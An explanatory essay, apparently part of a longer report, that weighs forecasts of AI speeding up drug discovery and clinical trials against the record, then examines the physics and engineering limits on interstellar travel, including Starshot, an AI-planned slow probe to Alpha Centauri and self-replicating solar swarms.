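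In October 2025 Google and Yale University presented a model trained to read gene activity in single cells as if it were text. The researchers wanted a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where the immune system was already weakly active. The model screened more than 4,000 drugs and picked out silmitasertib, which nobody had reported to have this effect. In human cells of a type the model had not seen in training, silmitasertib and a low dose of interferon, an immune signal, together raised the relevant marker by about 50%. This result is more impressive because the model made a new and specific prediction that an experiment then confirmed. Doctors had already tested silmitasertib against other cancers, so it is closer to use in patients than most drugs. The combination would still need trials, starting with small ones.

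It can be hard to tell what a general model has contributed. The co-scientist's most famous success was reproducing, in two days, an unpublished idea that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had taken years to reach, about how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. *New Scientist* later reported that the system could draw on a 2023 paper by the same team, which contained a strong hint of the answer.

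A similar dispute followed in September 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts are consistent with Claude having "helped", but if the group is right, Claude usefully built on other people's discovery rather than finding something they had missed. Either way, the enzyme system is a long way from medical use. CRISPR took 11 years from the decisive experiment of 2012 to its first approved treatment.

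### How forecasts compare with the record

Most forecasts by people who develop or finance drugs are much more modest than Amodei's. Goldman Sachs expects AI to shorten the path to market by about three years, or 20 to 25%. Half of that would come from faster discovery and the rest from quicker patient recruitment and data analysis. The head of Novartis hopes to save four years out of 12. The one to two and a half years saved at the start of rentosertib's development are roughly in line with Goldman's figure for discovery.

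| Forecast | Time for an average drug | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 years | 1 |
| Goldman Sachs, three years saved | 9 years | 1.3 |
| Novartis's chief executive | 8 years | 1.5 |
| A tenfold speed-up, as in the compressed 21st century | 1.2 years | 10 |

The comparison is not entirely fair to Amodei, because his forecast assumes powerful AI and counts extra drugs as well as faster development, while the smaller forecasts are about AI that drug companies can already buy or expect soon. The record so far supports the smaller forecasts but cannot refute his.

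Even insiders tend to be too hopeful about dates. In late 2023 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company's melanoma vaccine might be on sale in some countries by 2025. Moderna and its partner Merck then asked regulators about applying for approval on phase 2 results alone, and the FDA discouraged them. Bancel now expects a launch in 2027. Isomorphic's first trial is running at least a year late. Both delays came after promising results but before the treatments reached patients.

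Some in the industry would rather not forecast cures. Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people do it. Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology, fears that companies that raise billions of dollars by promising to end all disease are "potentially poisoning the well" for everyone else, because investors and the public may lose faith if the cures do not appear.

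### Lives saved so far

AI already helps researchers find candidate drugs faster, and zasocitinib, a molecule AI helped to choose, has worked very well in patients. These advances have not saved many lives yet. Zasocitinib treats psoriasis, which rarely kills; rentosertib is years from approval; and the cancer vaccine is not on sale.

Baricitinib is the strongest example of AI helping patients so far. In RECOVERY, a British trial, about half of more than 8,000 hospital patients with COVID-19 received the drug. Within 28 days, 12% of those given it had died, compared with 14% of those who had only the usual care. Doctors across the world then used it, so it has probably saved thousands of people. AI deserves only part of the credit, because doctors were already trying other medicines that calm the immune system, and someone would probably have tested baricitinib before long. But the suggestion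 to use it came within weeks of the first reports of the virus, and even a few months matter in a pandemic. Progress was also fast because the pill had already been through safety trials for arthritis.

AI may also save lives by finding cancers earlier. Demsas cites MASAI, a Swedish trial in which more than 100,000 women had mammograms. For half of them, two radiologists normally read each scan. For the others, AI rated how suspicious each scan looked, and a second radiologist read only the riskiest ones. The researchers counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often aggressive ones that screening has missed. Counting these cancers avoids mistaking earlier diagnosis for longer survival. The AI group had 12% fewer of them.

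In absolute terms, that was 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 1.76, or one fewer for about every 5,000 women screened. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the trial has not shown that fewer women died. It did show that screening with AI was no worse than the usual method and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Hospitals with too few radiologists can benefit from that reduction now.

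## How far clinical trials can be shortened

AI helped Insilico choose the molecule for the drug rentosertib in about 18 months, but the drug's phase 3 trial will take three years. Dario Amodei and Ruxandra Teslo disagree about whether better drugs would need such long trials. Teslo, a geneticist by training, co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns to make trials easier to run.

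Amodei grants that bureaucracy slows trials, but thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does more good than harm. He expects a drug that works really well to take about a year from start to finish. He cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months to win approval and, in his view, should have taken about two.

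Teslo replied in Asimov Press after hearing Amodei's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. She quotes Amodei as saying that trials might take one year, but in Patel's published transcript, Patel is the one who says "suppose it takes a year". Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". The misattribution barely affects her argument, because Amodei had already given the one-year figure in his essay.

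She argues that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the time a trial takes. AI may improve the odds, but researchers would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators, ship the drug to hospitals and wait for the results.

Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and they predict the effects of drugs so well that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed. By the same count, 57.8% of phase 3 trials succeed across all diseases, far above the FDA's figure of 25–30%. Yet because fractures are infrequent, osteoporosis trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

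The osteoporosis example shows that better odds of success do not by themselves shorten a trial. But Amodei also expects drugs to have much larger effects, which would reduce the evidence a trial needs.

### How many relapses a trial must count

Many cancer trials compare how long patients go before they relapse, get worse or die. Statisticians call each of these an event. The strength of the result depends on the number of events, which can be far smaller than the number of patients. The standard formula is:

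events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

- HR is the *hazard ratio*, the rate of events among patients on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. A drug that halves the rate has a hazard ratio of 0.5, and a useless one has a ratio of 1.
- ln is the natural logarithm, which measures how far the ratio is from "no effect". The logarithm of 1 is zero, and halving and doubling the rate are equally far from it.
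- 1.96 sets the standard of proof. With this value, a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference, for better or worse.
- 0.84 gives a drug that works as well as its makers hope an 80% chance of passing the test.
- 4 applies when the two groups are the same size. Unequal groups need more events.

The formula follows from the standard error of ln HR, which is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of events when the groups are equal. To meet both conditions, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors away from zero (1.96 + 0.84).

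A trial needs about 380 events to detect the benefit of a drug that cuts the event rate by 25%, about 66 if the drug cuts it by 50%, and about 22 if it cuts it by 70%. Amodei is therefore right that excellent drugs need much less evidence. But a trial with only 22 events would leave doctors unsure how good the drug was, because if the measured reduction were 70%, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 87%.

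### Fast cancers and slow ones

The time a trial takes to collect its events depends on the disease. In advanced pancreatic cancer, half of patients typically get worse within about six months, even on chemotherapy. In some early-stage breast cancers, only about 3% of patients relapse each year after treatment. The table applies these two rates to a trial that enrols 600 patients evenly over two years and counts events from the first day.

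| Cut in event rate | Events needed | Half get worse within six months | 3% relapse each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 380 | 2 years | About 40 years |
| 50% | 66 | 9 months | 6 years |
| 70% | 22 | 5 months | 3 years |

In the fast cancer, a trial could show that a very good drug works before it had finished enrolling patients. In the slow one, the wait lasts years because relapses are so rare. Once all 600 patients have joined, the comparison group has about nine relapses a year, and a group taking a drug that cuts relapses by 70% has fewer than three. The trial of a better drug still finishes sooner because it needs far fewer relapses to show a benefit, but the drug also makes those relapses accumulate more slowly.

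Each successful drug makes this problem worse. If a drug that halves relapses becomes the standard treatment, the next trial's comparison group relapses at 1.5% a year. A trial of the same size would need more than 11 years to test a second drug that halves the rate again.

Companies can shorten trials by enrolling more patients. If they enrolled 3,000 people over the same two years, the slow trial would take about six years for the weakest drug in the table, two years for the middle one and 15 months for the best. But they would have to recruit those patients, and only about 7% of Americans with cancer join a treatment trial. Because that share is so low, better recruitment could speed up trials without any new science.

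The calculation also assumes that a drug works equally well over time. A very short trial could overstate the benefit of drugs that stop working when the tumour adapts, and miss the benefit of vaccines, which may take months to have an effect.

### Why the COVID vaccines were so fast

The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had a very large effect on a disease that was spreading quickly. In a trial of about 43,000 people, researchers counted 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. For a 95% reduction, the formula requires only about four cases.

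Even so, fewer than 1% of the placebo group fell ill in the months before the result, so the trial needed tens of thousands of volunteers. They came forward because of the pandemic, and governments paid companies to build factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Teslo's point about waiting applied here too, because the FDA would not authorise a vaccine until at least half the participants had gone two months without serious problems after their final dose. Amodei thinks the whole process should have taken two months, the same time as this safety check alone.

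### Where the years go

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, estimated that between 2011 and 2020 drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the start of phase 1 to approval. Amodei gives seven to eight years. The phase lengths below are the trade group's averages for all diseases, and individual cancer drugs can differ widely from them.

| Stage | Time | How AI could help | How reform could help |
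|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing to test in people | Unneeded data can add 6–12 months | Predict side effects, draft documents | Ask only for what phase 1 requires |
| Opening a US trial | Up to 13 months after permission | Choose hospitals, draft protocols | Simplify ethics reviews and contracts |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | Predict the right dose | Cut delays between doses and trials |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | Find patients likely to benefit | Combine it with another phase |
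| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | Design drugs with larger effects | Accept earlier signs of benefit |
| Final review | 1.3 years | Check and summarise data | Review results as they arrive |

The 13 months come from Mondaq's *HHS Launches Operation TrialBlazer To Advance US Clinical Research Leadership*. Before those 13 months, companies can wait 60 days to meet the FDA and another 30 for permission to start. In China, they must begin within 12 weeks of applying. A senior official writes in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China. Such delays depend on institutions, and other countries have already shown how to reduce them.

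Neither AI nor reform can remove the need to wait and see how patients react to a drug. In a typical phase 1 cancer trial, doctors give a low dose to a few patients and watch them for about four weeks before trying a higher one. Testing six doses this way takes about six months. AI might predict a better starting dose and let doctors skip some steps, but they would still have to watch the patients at each dose they tested.

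Some cancer drugs can skip a stage, and Hwang (2026), in written testimony to the US House of Representatives, points out that early cancer trials may provide the main evidence for approval. Suppose a company could open a trial in three months, find the dose in six, go straight to the decisive trial and get an approval decision in two months. With a drug that cut the event rate by 50 to 70%, the programme would take 16 to 20 months in the fast cancer. In the slow one, it would take about four to seven years with 600 patients, or two to three with 3,000. Amodei's year is not far off for a very effective drug against a fast cancer, if everything goes well, but it is much too short for most attempts to prevent relapse after early-stage disease.

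### Earlier signs that a drug works

Surrogate endpoints, early signs that can stand in for survival, offer the best hope of shortening the slow trials. They also influence which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which about 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The researchers estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23%, partly because the company could sell the drug for longer before its patent ran out.

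Some surrogates work well. In 2005 Daniel Sargent and colleagues pooled 18 trials with nearly 21,000 colon cancer patients. They found that the share alive without a relapse after three years reliably predicted the share alive after five. Later trials could therefore report two years earlier.

Other surrogate measures have misled doctors. In 2008 the FDA gave bevacizumab *accelerated approval* for advanced breast cancer because it roughly doubled the time before tumours grew. This kind of approval lets patients have a drug on early evidence while its maker continues to test it. Further trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, follow-up trials had shown that the drug helped patients live longer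 or better in 20 cases (43%). The rest can't all be counted as failures, because some trials were unfinished or had measured only another surrogate.

To check a surrogate, researchers need trials in which treatments changed both the early sign and survival. Transformer calls the problem circular, because AI could help find early signs that make trials faster, but it would have to learn from trials that run at today's pace. Data from past trials could partly avoid this problem. Sargent's team used trials that others had already finished, and AI could search the records of many more. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate for fractures, and blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow, unclear process rather than a lack of scientific ability.

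But a surrogate that works for one type of drug can fail for another. In a 2015 lung cancer trial, half the patients on nivolumab, which helps the immune system attack tumours, got worse within 2.3 months, compared with 4.2 months on chemotherapy. Yet patients on nivolumab typically lived longer, 12.2 months against 9.4. A trial that judged the drugs by how soon patients got worse would have favoured chemotherapy. This complicates Amodei's case, because he expects AI to create entirely new forms of treatment. The more unusual a treatment is, the less researchers can rely on surrogates tested with older drugs.

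### Simulated patients

A computer model could also replace some of the patients in the comparison group. Researchers would train it on records of people who received the usual treatment, and it would estimate how the trial's patients would have fared without the new drug. Amodei calls this a synthetic control arm.

A perfect model could save a lot of time. All 600 patients could then take the drug, and chance would affect only one group's results. The trial would need a quarter as many events, or about 17 for a drug that halves relapses. In the slow cancer, the trial would take about three years instead of six.

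A small error in the model can make a useless drug look effective. If the model predicted 25% more relapses than would have happened without the drug, a drug with no effect would appear to cut relapses by 20%, and enrolling more patients would not correct the mistake. Such errors are likely because people who join trials are often healthier than those who do not. Randomly assigning some participants to a comparison group avoids this problem.

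Regulators accept limited versions of the idea. In 2014 the FDA gave accelerated approval to blinatumomab, a leukaemia drug, after a trial with no comparison group. Researchers judged the result against past patients' records, and a later randomised trial confirmed that the drug extended life. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed the American company Unlearn's method for predicting how each participant would do on a placebo. Researchers who use the method still include a placebo group, but it can be smaller.

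Simulating how people respond to a new drug is much harder, because nobody has data on its effects after five years. Fierce Biotech's *Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials* reports that the FDA updated its draft guidance on using computer models to choose doses in June 2026. Accepting simulated patients as proof that a drug works would be a much bigger step.

### What Amodei and Teslo would change

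In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks regulators to set standards for AI methods now, so that they can drop unnecessary tests as soon as the methods work. Besides synthetic control arms, his list includes:

- models of how the body handles a drug and how the drug acts on the body
- predictions of toxicity, to avoid tests in several animal species
- more accurate choice of doses, so that trials need to test fewer of them
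- analysis of large datasets to find and check surrogate endpoints

He also wants more flexible forms of accelerated approval, and thinks regulators should not be too sceptical when a drug works very well "out of the blue".

Teslo mainly proposes that the United States copy Australia's system for early trials. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most of these trials and the researchers notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review the plan before a trial starts. She says Australian hospitals can start giving people a drug about twice as fast, though she bases this on informal interviews. She would keep closer FDA control for riskier treatments, such as new gene therapies.

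Amodei and Teslo both want better surrogate endpoints and less duplicated work, but they differ on what early trials are for. Amodei hopes AI will make some tests unnecessary, while Teslo wants many more small trials because they provide the human data that AI needs to make good predictions. Teslo's reform would be useful even if AI falls short of expectations, whereas Amodei's depends on AI predictions becoming reliable. Still, little would be lost by setting the standards in advance if the predictions did not become reliable.

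Faster early trials can also be dangerous. Hwang warns that drugs can cause unexpected harm when laboratory and animal tests fail to predict how people react. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure after receiving the antibody TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of the dose that seemed safe in animals. Better predictions might prevent such harm, but regulators cannot know that a prediction is better until someone has tested it in people.

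### What regulators changed in 2026

The US government moved towards Teslo's position. On 22 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, announced Operation TrialBlazer, a programme to speed up trials and win back research from China and Australia. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says companies often submit more manufacturing data than a first trial requires. The agency has clarified its rules and expects this to save 6 to 12 months, or 5 to 10% of the trade group's 10.5 years. The department estimates that the whole programme could halve the time trials take, according to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program*.

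On 15 September the FDA formally launched a pilot scheme that pairs drug companies with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The institutions will help companies prepare their applications, which the companies can submit in parts. BioCentury (2026) reported that the first applications would come in 2027, so the scheme has no results yet.

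The FDA's Operation TrialBlazer may also address only the smaller source of delays in early trials. In BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out*, Harpreet Singh, a former head of one of the FDA's cancer divisions, says most of these delays come from the hospitals and clinics that run the trials, not from the agency. Mondaq's *Operation TrialBlazer* raises the opposite worry, that the government may be putting speed ahead of sound evidence and patient safety.

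In February the FDA also made one good late-stage trial, backed by other evidence, its usual requirement for approval, according to conference notes in SDD Wiki's *Session XI*. This matters less for cancer, where the agency had already approved many drugs on a single trial. The notes also give a median approval time of 54.5 days for drugs in a special priority scheme, against a standard target of ten months. The scheme saves those drugs about eight months at the end of the process, but the trials that come first still have to wait for patients to relapse.

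Larger changes need Congress. In its 2027 budget request, the FDA asks for a notification system as an alternative to the current permission process, according to NSCEB, a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology and national security. This is close to what Teslo proposed. Another proposal, the Clinical Trial Modernization Act, is meant to reduce the costs and travel that keep patients out of trials. Nearly 200 health groups backed it in July, according to 1Day Sooner's *What Do We Mean By Clinical Trial Abundance (CTA)?*. In late November Congress was still considering legislation to modernise trials, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026).

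## What physics and construction allow in interstellar travel

A clinical trial can go no faster than the disease it studies. Starship engineering doesn't have that constraint, but a starship needs an enormous amount of energy, and simple arithmetic rules out most ways of supplying it, however capable AI becomes. The arithmetic does allow some designs, but nobody yet knows how to build them.

### Why rockets run out of fuel

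A rocket moves forwards by throwing material backwards. It has to carry that material with it, so it burns much of its fuel just to push the rest. Tsiolkovsky, whose 1903 calculation about liquid fuels Denain and Ho admire, put this into the *rocket equation*:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(*v* ÷ *u*)

Here *v* is the total change in speed, *u* is the speed of the exhaust and e is about 2.72. Each time the required change in speed rises by *u*, the starting mass the rocket needs is multiplied by about 2.72. The table applies the equation to a ship that flies past its target at 0.1c, or 30,000 kilometres per second, and to one that reaches the same speed and then stops at the target.

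| Engine | Exhaust speed | Starting mass per tonne that arrives, without stopping | With stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical (hydrogen and oxygen) | 4.5 km/s | About 10²⁸⁹⁵ tonnes | About 10⁵⁷⁹⁰ tonnes |
| Ion thruster (electrically charged gas) | 40 km/s | About 10³²⁶ tonnes | About 10⁶⁵¹ tonnes |
| Fusion | 10,000 km/s | 20 tonnes | 400 tonnes |
| Better fusion | 20,000 km/s | 4.5 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

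The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If a chemical rocket could burn all of them to accelerate the last one, that atom would reach about 830 kilometres per second, less than 0.3% of the speed of light. No AI can design a chemical starship that travels at 10% of the speed of light, because chemical fuel does not hold enough energy.

Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the Sun, releases more than 20 million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical rocket fuel. That makes a ship travelling at 10% of the speed of light possible in principle. In the 1970s members of the British Interplanetary Society designed a fusion ship called Daedalus. It would weigh 54,000 tonnes at the start, including 50,000 tonnes of fuel, and fly past Barnard's Star at 12% of the speed of light after about 50 years. The fuel included some 30,000 tonnes of helium-3, which is so rare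 on Earth that the designers planned to spend 20 years collecting it from Jupiter's atmosphere.

### The energy bill

An object's energy of motion is half its mass times its speed squared. At a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c), that is about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram, so a 1,000-tonne ship needs about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* puts the world's average rate of energy use at 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts), which is about 5.7 × 10²⁰ joules a year. The ship would therefore carry as much energy as the whole world uses in nine or ten months, which would also make it an extremely destructive weapon.

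A rocket needs more energy than this, because much of the energy goes into the exhaust. With exhaust at 10,000 kilometres per second, the fusion ship would use as much energy to reach 0.1c as the world uses in about 20 months. If it also had to stop, it would use about 35 years' worth. If it carried no fuel for stopping and took four years to reach 0.1c, its engine would need an average power of 7.5 terawatts, two fifths of what humanity uses. If only 1% of that leaked into the ship as heat, the crew would have to get rid of 75 gigawatts.

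Cotra forecast "near-light-speed" spacecraft, which are much harder to build. At 0.99c, each kilogram carries about 1,200 times as much energy as at 0.1c. A fusion rocket with the same exhaust speed would need fuel with more than ten times the mass of the Sun to bring one gram to 0.99c. A spacecraft this fast would have to use a far more energetic fuel, such as antimatter, or be pushed from outside.

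### Pushing a sail with light

A ship that leaves its engine at home escapes the rocket equation. Light exerts a small push on whatever it hits, and a mirror that reflects all of it feels a thrust of

thrust = 2 × power of the beam ÷ *c*

Breakthrough Starshot would use this push. *Exoplanet Terra Incognita* (2018) gives its main figures: a probe of one gram or less, a laser array covering a square kilometre, a beam of 100 gigawatts and a speed of 0.2c. By the formula, the beam would push with about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of a 68-kilogram person. That force would accelerate a one-gram probe at 68,000 times Earth's gravity. The probe would reach 0.2c in about 90 seconds, after travelling 2.7 million kilometres, seven times the distance to the Moon.

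In 90 seconds, Starshot's beam would emit a surprisingly modest 2.5 gigawatt-hours, about what 240 American homes use in a year. Batteries could store that energy, so the project would not need 100 new power stations. The difficulty is delivering it in a minute and a half to a target a few metres wide.

*The Andromeda Study* (Hein, Long and colleagues, 2017) proposed a gentler version, in which a 15-gigawatt laser in space would push a 23-gram probe to 0.1c for a 50-year mission. But by the same formula, the weaker laser would have to push the probe for almost two hours and stay focused over about 100 million kilometres.

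Several problems remain unsolved:

- *The laser.* The strongest continuous lasers that armies are developing produce a few hundred kilowatts. Starshot needs at least 200,000 times as much, from a vast number of small lasers whose light waves stay in step after passing through the air. Kevin Parkin, who modelled the system for the project, assumed that lasers would cost one cent per watt. At $10 per watt, the lasers alone would cost $1 trillion.
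- *The sail.* If a sail four metres wide absorbed just one part in 100,000 of the light, it would take in a megawatt of heat. It must also stay flat and centred in the beam while it weighs about as much as a paper clip.
- *Dust.* At 0.2c a grain weighing a millionth of a gram hits with the energy of about 430 grams of TNT. Most grains are far smaller, and the plan is to send a thousand probes so that some survive.
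- *The signal.* Suppose the probe sends its pictures home with a one-watt laser through a ten-centimetre lens. The beam would be about a billion kilometres wide when it reached Earth, and a receiver covering a square kilometre would catch only a handful of photons each second.

Starshot's probes could not stop, but a larger sail could brake by turning towards the target star and using the pressure of the star's light. *Deceleration of high-velocity interstellar photon sails into bound orbits at α Centauri* (2017) describes how such a sail could swing past all three stars of the Alpha Centauri system, losing speed at each. The stars line up for this only about once every 80 years, next in 2035. The highest speed the sail could shed is 17,050 kilometres per second, according to *Optimized trajectories to the nearest stars using lightweight high-velocity photon sails* (2017). At that speed the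 voyage takes about 77 years. Starshot's probes would arrive at three and a half times that speed, which is too fast to stop this way.

### What became of Starshot

The project's executive director, Pete Worden, wrote that "we have put the program on hold" and that he was trying to pass parts of it on to others, as quoted in Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. Yuri Milner had pledged $100 million. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose research inspired much of the plan, calculated that the project paid out only about $4.5 million, in roughly 30 contracts, *Today in Science* (2025) reported.

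The physicist Jim Benford disputes that this was a failure. In Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026), he complains that others now wrongly describe the project as cancelled and that the magazine did not interview its leaders, though the magazine says Worden declined an interview. In Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026), he points to many papers published since the hold and mentions that Parkin has worked out how people might travel, in future centuries, on sails more than 100 metres wide. The papers support Benford's view that the research was productive, but they don't bring a laser any closer to being built. Lubin's figure suggests that Starshot ran short of money while it still had plenty of ideas.

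### An AI plans a voyage of 73,000 years

On 1 September 2026 a non-profit group near Seattle announced a much slower mission. Fermi Explorer would send a one-kilogram payload towards Alpha Centauri before the end of 2029, for less than $15 million. An AI system found the route. Physical Superintelligence, a start-up with $58 million in funding, made the system, according to Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026).

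The search took about a week. Grasso (2026), in *Il piano per raggiungere Alpha Centauri passa da un'IA*, reports that the system used 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The journalist Michelle Kim, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026), wrote that the system combined well-known manoeuvres in a way the mission's team had not considered.

The spacecraft would use a solar-powered ion thruster. A small craft that spirals outwards gets too little sunlight to keep accelerating, so the AI's route goes inwards first. The craft would thrust against its direction of travel and fall to 0.42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, about as close as Mercury, where sunlight is several times stronger. Each burst of thrust also adds more energy there, because the craft is moving faster and its energy depends on the square of its speed. Going from 10 to 11 kilometres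 per second adds 10.5 million joules per kilogram, while going from 60 to 61 adds 60.5 million.

After about 12 years of loops around the Sun, the craft would leave the solar system and settle at 23.64 kilometres per second. The most economical voyage to Alpha Centauri would take 73,012 years, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Humanity could start an 80,000-year journey to Alpha Centauri in 2029*. The mission's own plan has a speed of 24.2 kilometres per second and a coast of 79,500 years, GeekWire reported. Even then, the craft might pass the stars at 2,600 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

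The AI system wrote the technical report from start to finish, and the report carries a warning that it "did not undergo comprehensive human peer review". A second implementation of the calculations reproduced the main figures to within 0.5%, and a separate analysis by the mission's team largely agrees. The trajectory is therefore probably sound, but the engineering is tight. A reader posted the report's abstract below Knight's article *This tiny space mission wants to reach Alpha Centauri*. It gives these conclusions:

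- The system found no route for a 100-kilogram craft that starts from a low orbit around the Earth.
- A craft of about 150 kilograms could manage it, with "fragile margins", or the lighter one could start from a higher orbit.
- The median cost estimate was about $16 million, slightly more than the mission's limit.

The astronomer Phil Plait thinks the mission could work but doubts that it has much point. In *NASA has launched five interstellar missions*, he notes that NASA already has five probes on their way out of the solar system. He describes the manoeuvre as well understood and compares it to pumping your legs on a swing.

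It is impressive that the AI took only a week to find a route that experienced people had missed, but it improved the mission's design without improving the engine. The craft would travel about 40% faster than Voyager 1, which is still some 1,300 times slower than 0.1c. No better route could close that gap, because an ion thruster's exhaust is far too slow.

### AI in sails and fusion

Neural networks have also helped design a better sail. In a 2025 paper on pentagonal photonic crystal mirrors, Lucas Norder, Richard Norte and colleagues used one to search for a pattern of tiny holes that would make a sheet both lighter and more reflective. The search found an unfamiliar arrangement based on pentagons. The researchers then made a sheet 60 millimetres square and 200 nanometres thick, with more than a billion features, and cut the cost per square metre by a factor of nearly 9,000.

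This is progress on one of Starshot's hardest parts. A four-metre-wide sail would need more than 4,000 times the area, and nobody has tested such a sheet in a beam anywhere near full strength. The propulsion method is the one Starshot already planned.

In fusion, AI has mainly helped to control plasma, the electrically charged gas in which the nuclei join. A reactor called a tokamak holds the plasma with magnets, which need constant adjustment. In 2022 researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI in a simulator, then let it run all 19 control coils of a real tokamak. It held the plasma in several shapes, and held two separate plasmas at once. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI to predict one kind of instability 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to avoid it.

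Such control could bring fusion power stations sooner, and building them would teach much that engine designers need to know. But a fusion rocket has to let plasma stream out in one direction at thousands of kilometres per second, whereas a tokamak confines it. Daedalus would instead have set off 250 small fusion explosions every second for years. In 2022 the American National Ignition Facility became the first laboratory to get more energy from a fusion explosion than its lasers delivered, but it fires at most a few shots a day. No one has yet built a fusion engine designed by AI.

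### Taking Mercury apart

A far more ambitious plan avoids large engines for the outward journey. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg asked why no aliens have visibly spread through the universe. They argued that spreading is easy for an advanced civilisation, and that humanity could probably start in the foreseeable future.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to mine the planet and make more panels, which they launch into orbit around the Sun to power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that turning rock into working panels in orbit takes five years. The swarm grows so fast that Mercury is gone in about 31 years, with most of the work done in the last four. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong assumes that half the planet's mass is usable, which would be enough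 to surround the Sun with a layer half a millimetre thick.

The swarm then launches self-replicating probes at half the speed of light or more. The lightest version of their copying machinery weighs 30 grams. About six hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy they could reach. Because the swarm launches them, the probes carry fuel only to slow down. For a fusion ship travelling at 10% of the speed of light, carrying only that fuel would cut the starting mass from 400 tonnes to 20 for each tonne delivered.

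The optimistic case is strongest on energy. In about a twenty-thousandth of a second, the Sun gives off enough energy to accelerate the 1,000-tonne fusion ship and stop it at its destination.

The self-replicating machines are the weak part of the case, because nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock, even on Earth with people to help. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes large self-replicating probes as within "immediate human capacities", but this is a judgement about what engineers could do, and no working example exists. A 30-gram machine that does the same job is far more speculative.

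The 31-year figure also depends heavily on the growth rate. To grow from one square kilometre to a complete shell, the panel area must double about 55 times, which over 31 years means once every seven months on average. If it doubled once a year, the shell would take 55 years. If it doubled every 2.5 years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated from construction times, the shell would take almost 140.

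Launching the probes is hard too. Electronics in guided artillery shells survive accelerations of around 10,000 g. An electromagnetic gun that accelerated a probe at that rate to half the speed of light would have to be about 110 million kilometres long, three quarters of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Lasers could replace the gun, but they would face the same problems as Starshot.

Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years begin only once the self-copying machines work, and they did not estimate how long the machines would take to develop. A delay of even a million years would hardly matter to their argument about aliens, but a forecast about this century needs a firm timetable.

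### Solar power that builds more solar power

Binder asks a similar question about machines on Earth, with far more detail about materials. He uses *energy payback time*, the time a power source needs to produce the energy used to make it. A panel that takes 100 units of energy to build and produces ten a day has a payback time of ten days. This limits how fast a system of such panels can grow.

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder assumes plentiful robot labour and designs everything to last one year. His panel is a thin plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers spread over fields. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots roll it out and staple it to the ground. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system generates the energy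 used to make it in about ten days. After adding the energy needed to build the factories and the delays while they start up, Binder finds that the system could double in 16 days. His other designs double in 9 to 23 days.

He acknowledges the design's weak points. The light-absorbing layer uses perovskites, which companies do not yet produce on the necessary scale. The batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours but not for a year. His trucks and other transport are worth one-nineteenth as much energy, relative to the work they do, as today's. Claude helped to design the system and estimate the lightest possible factories. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, though he thinks engineers could find other sources or designs.

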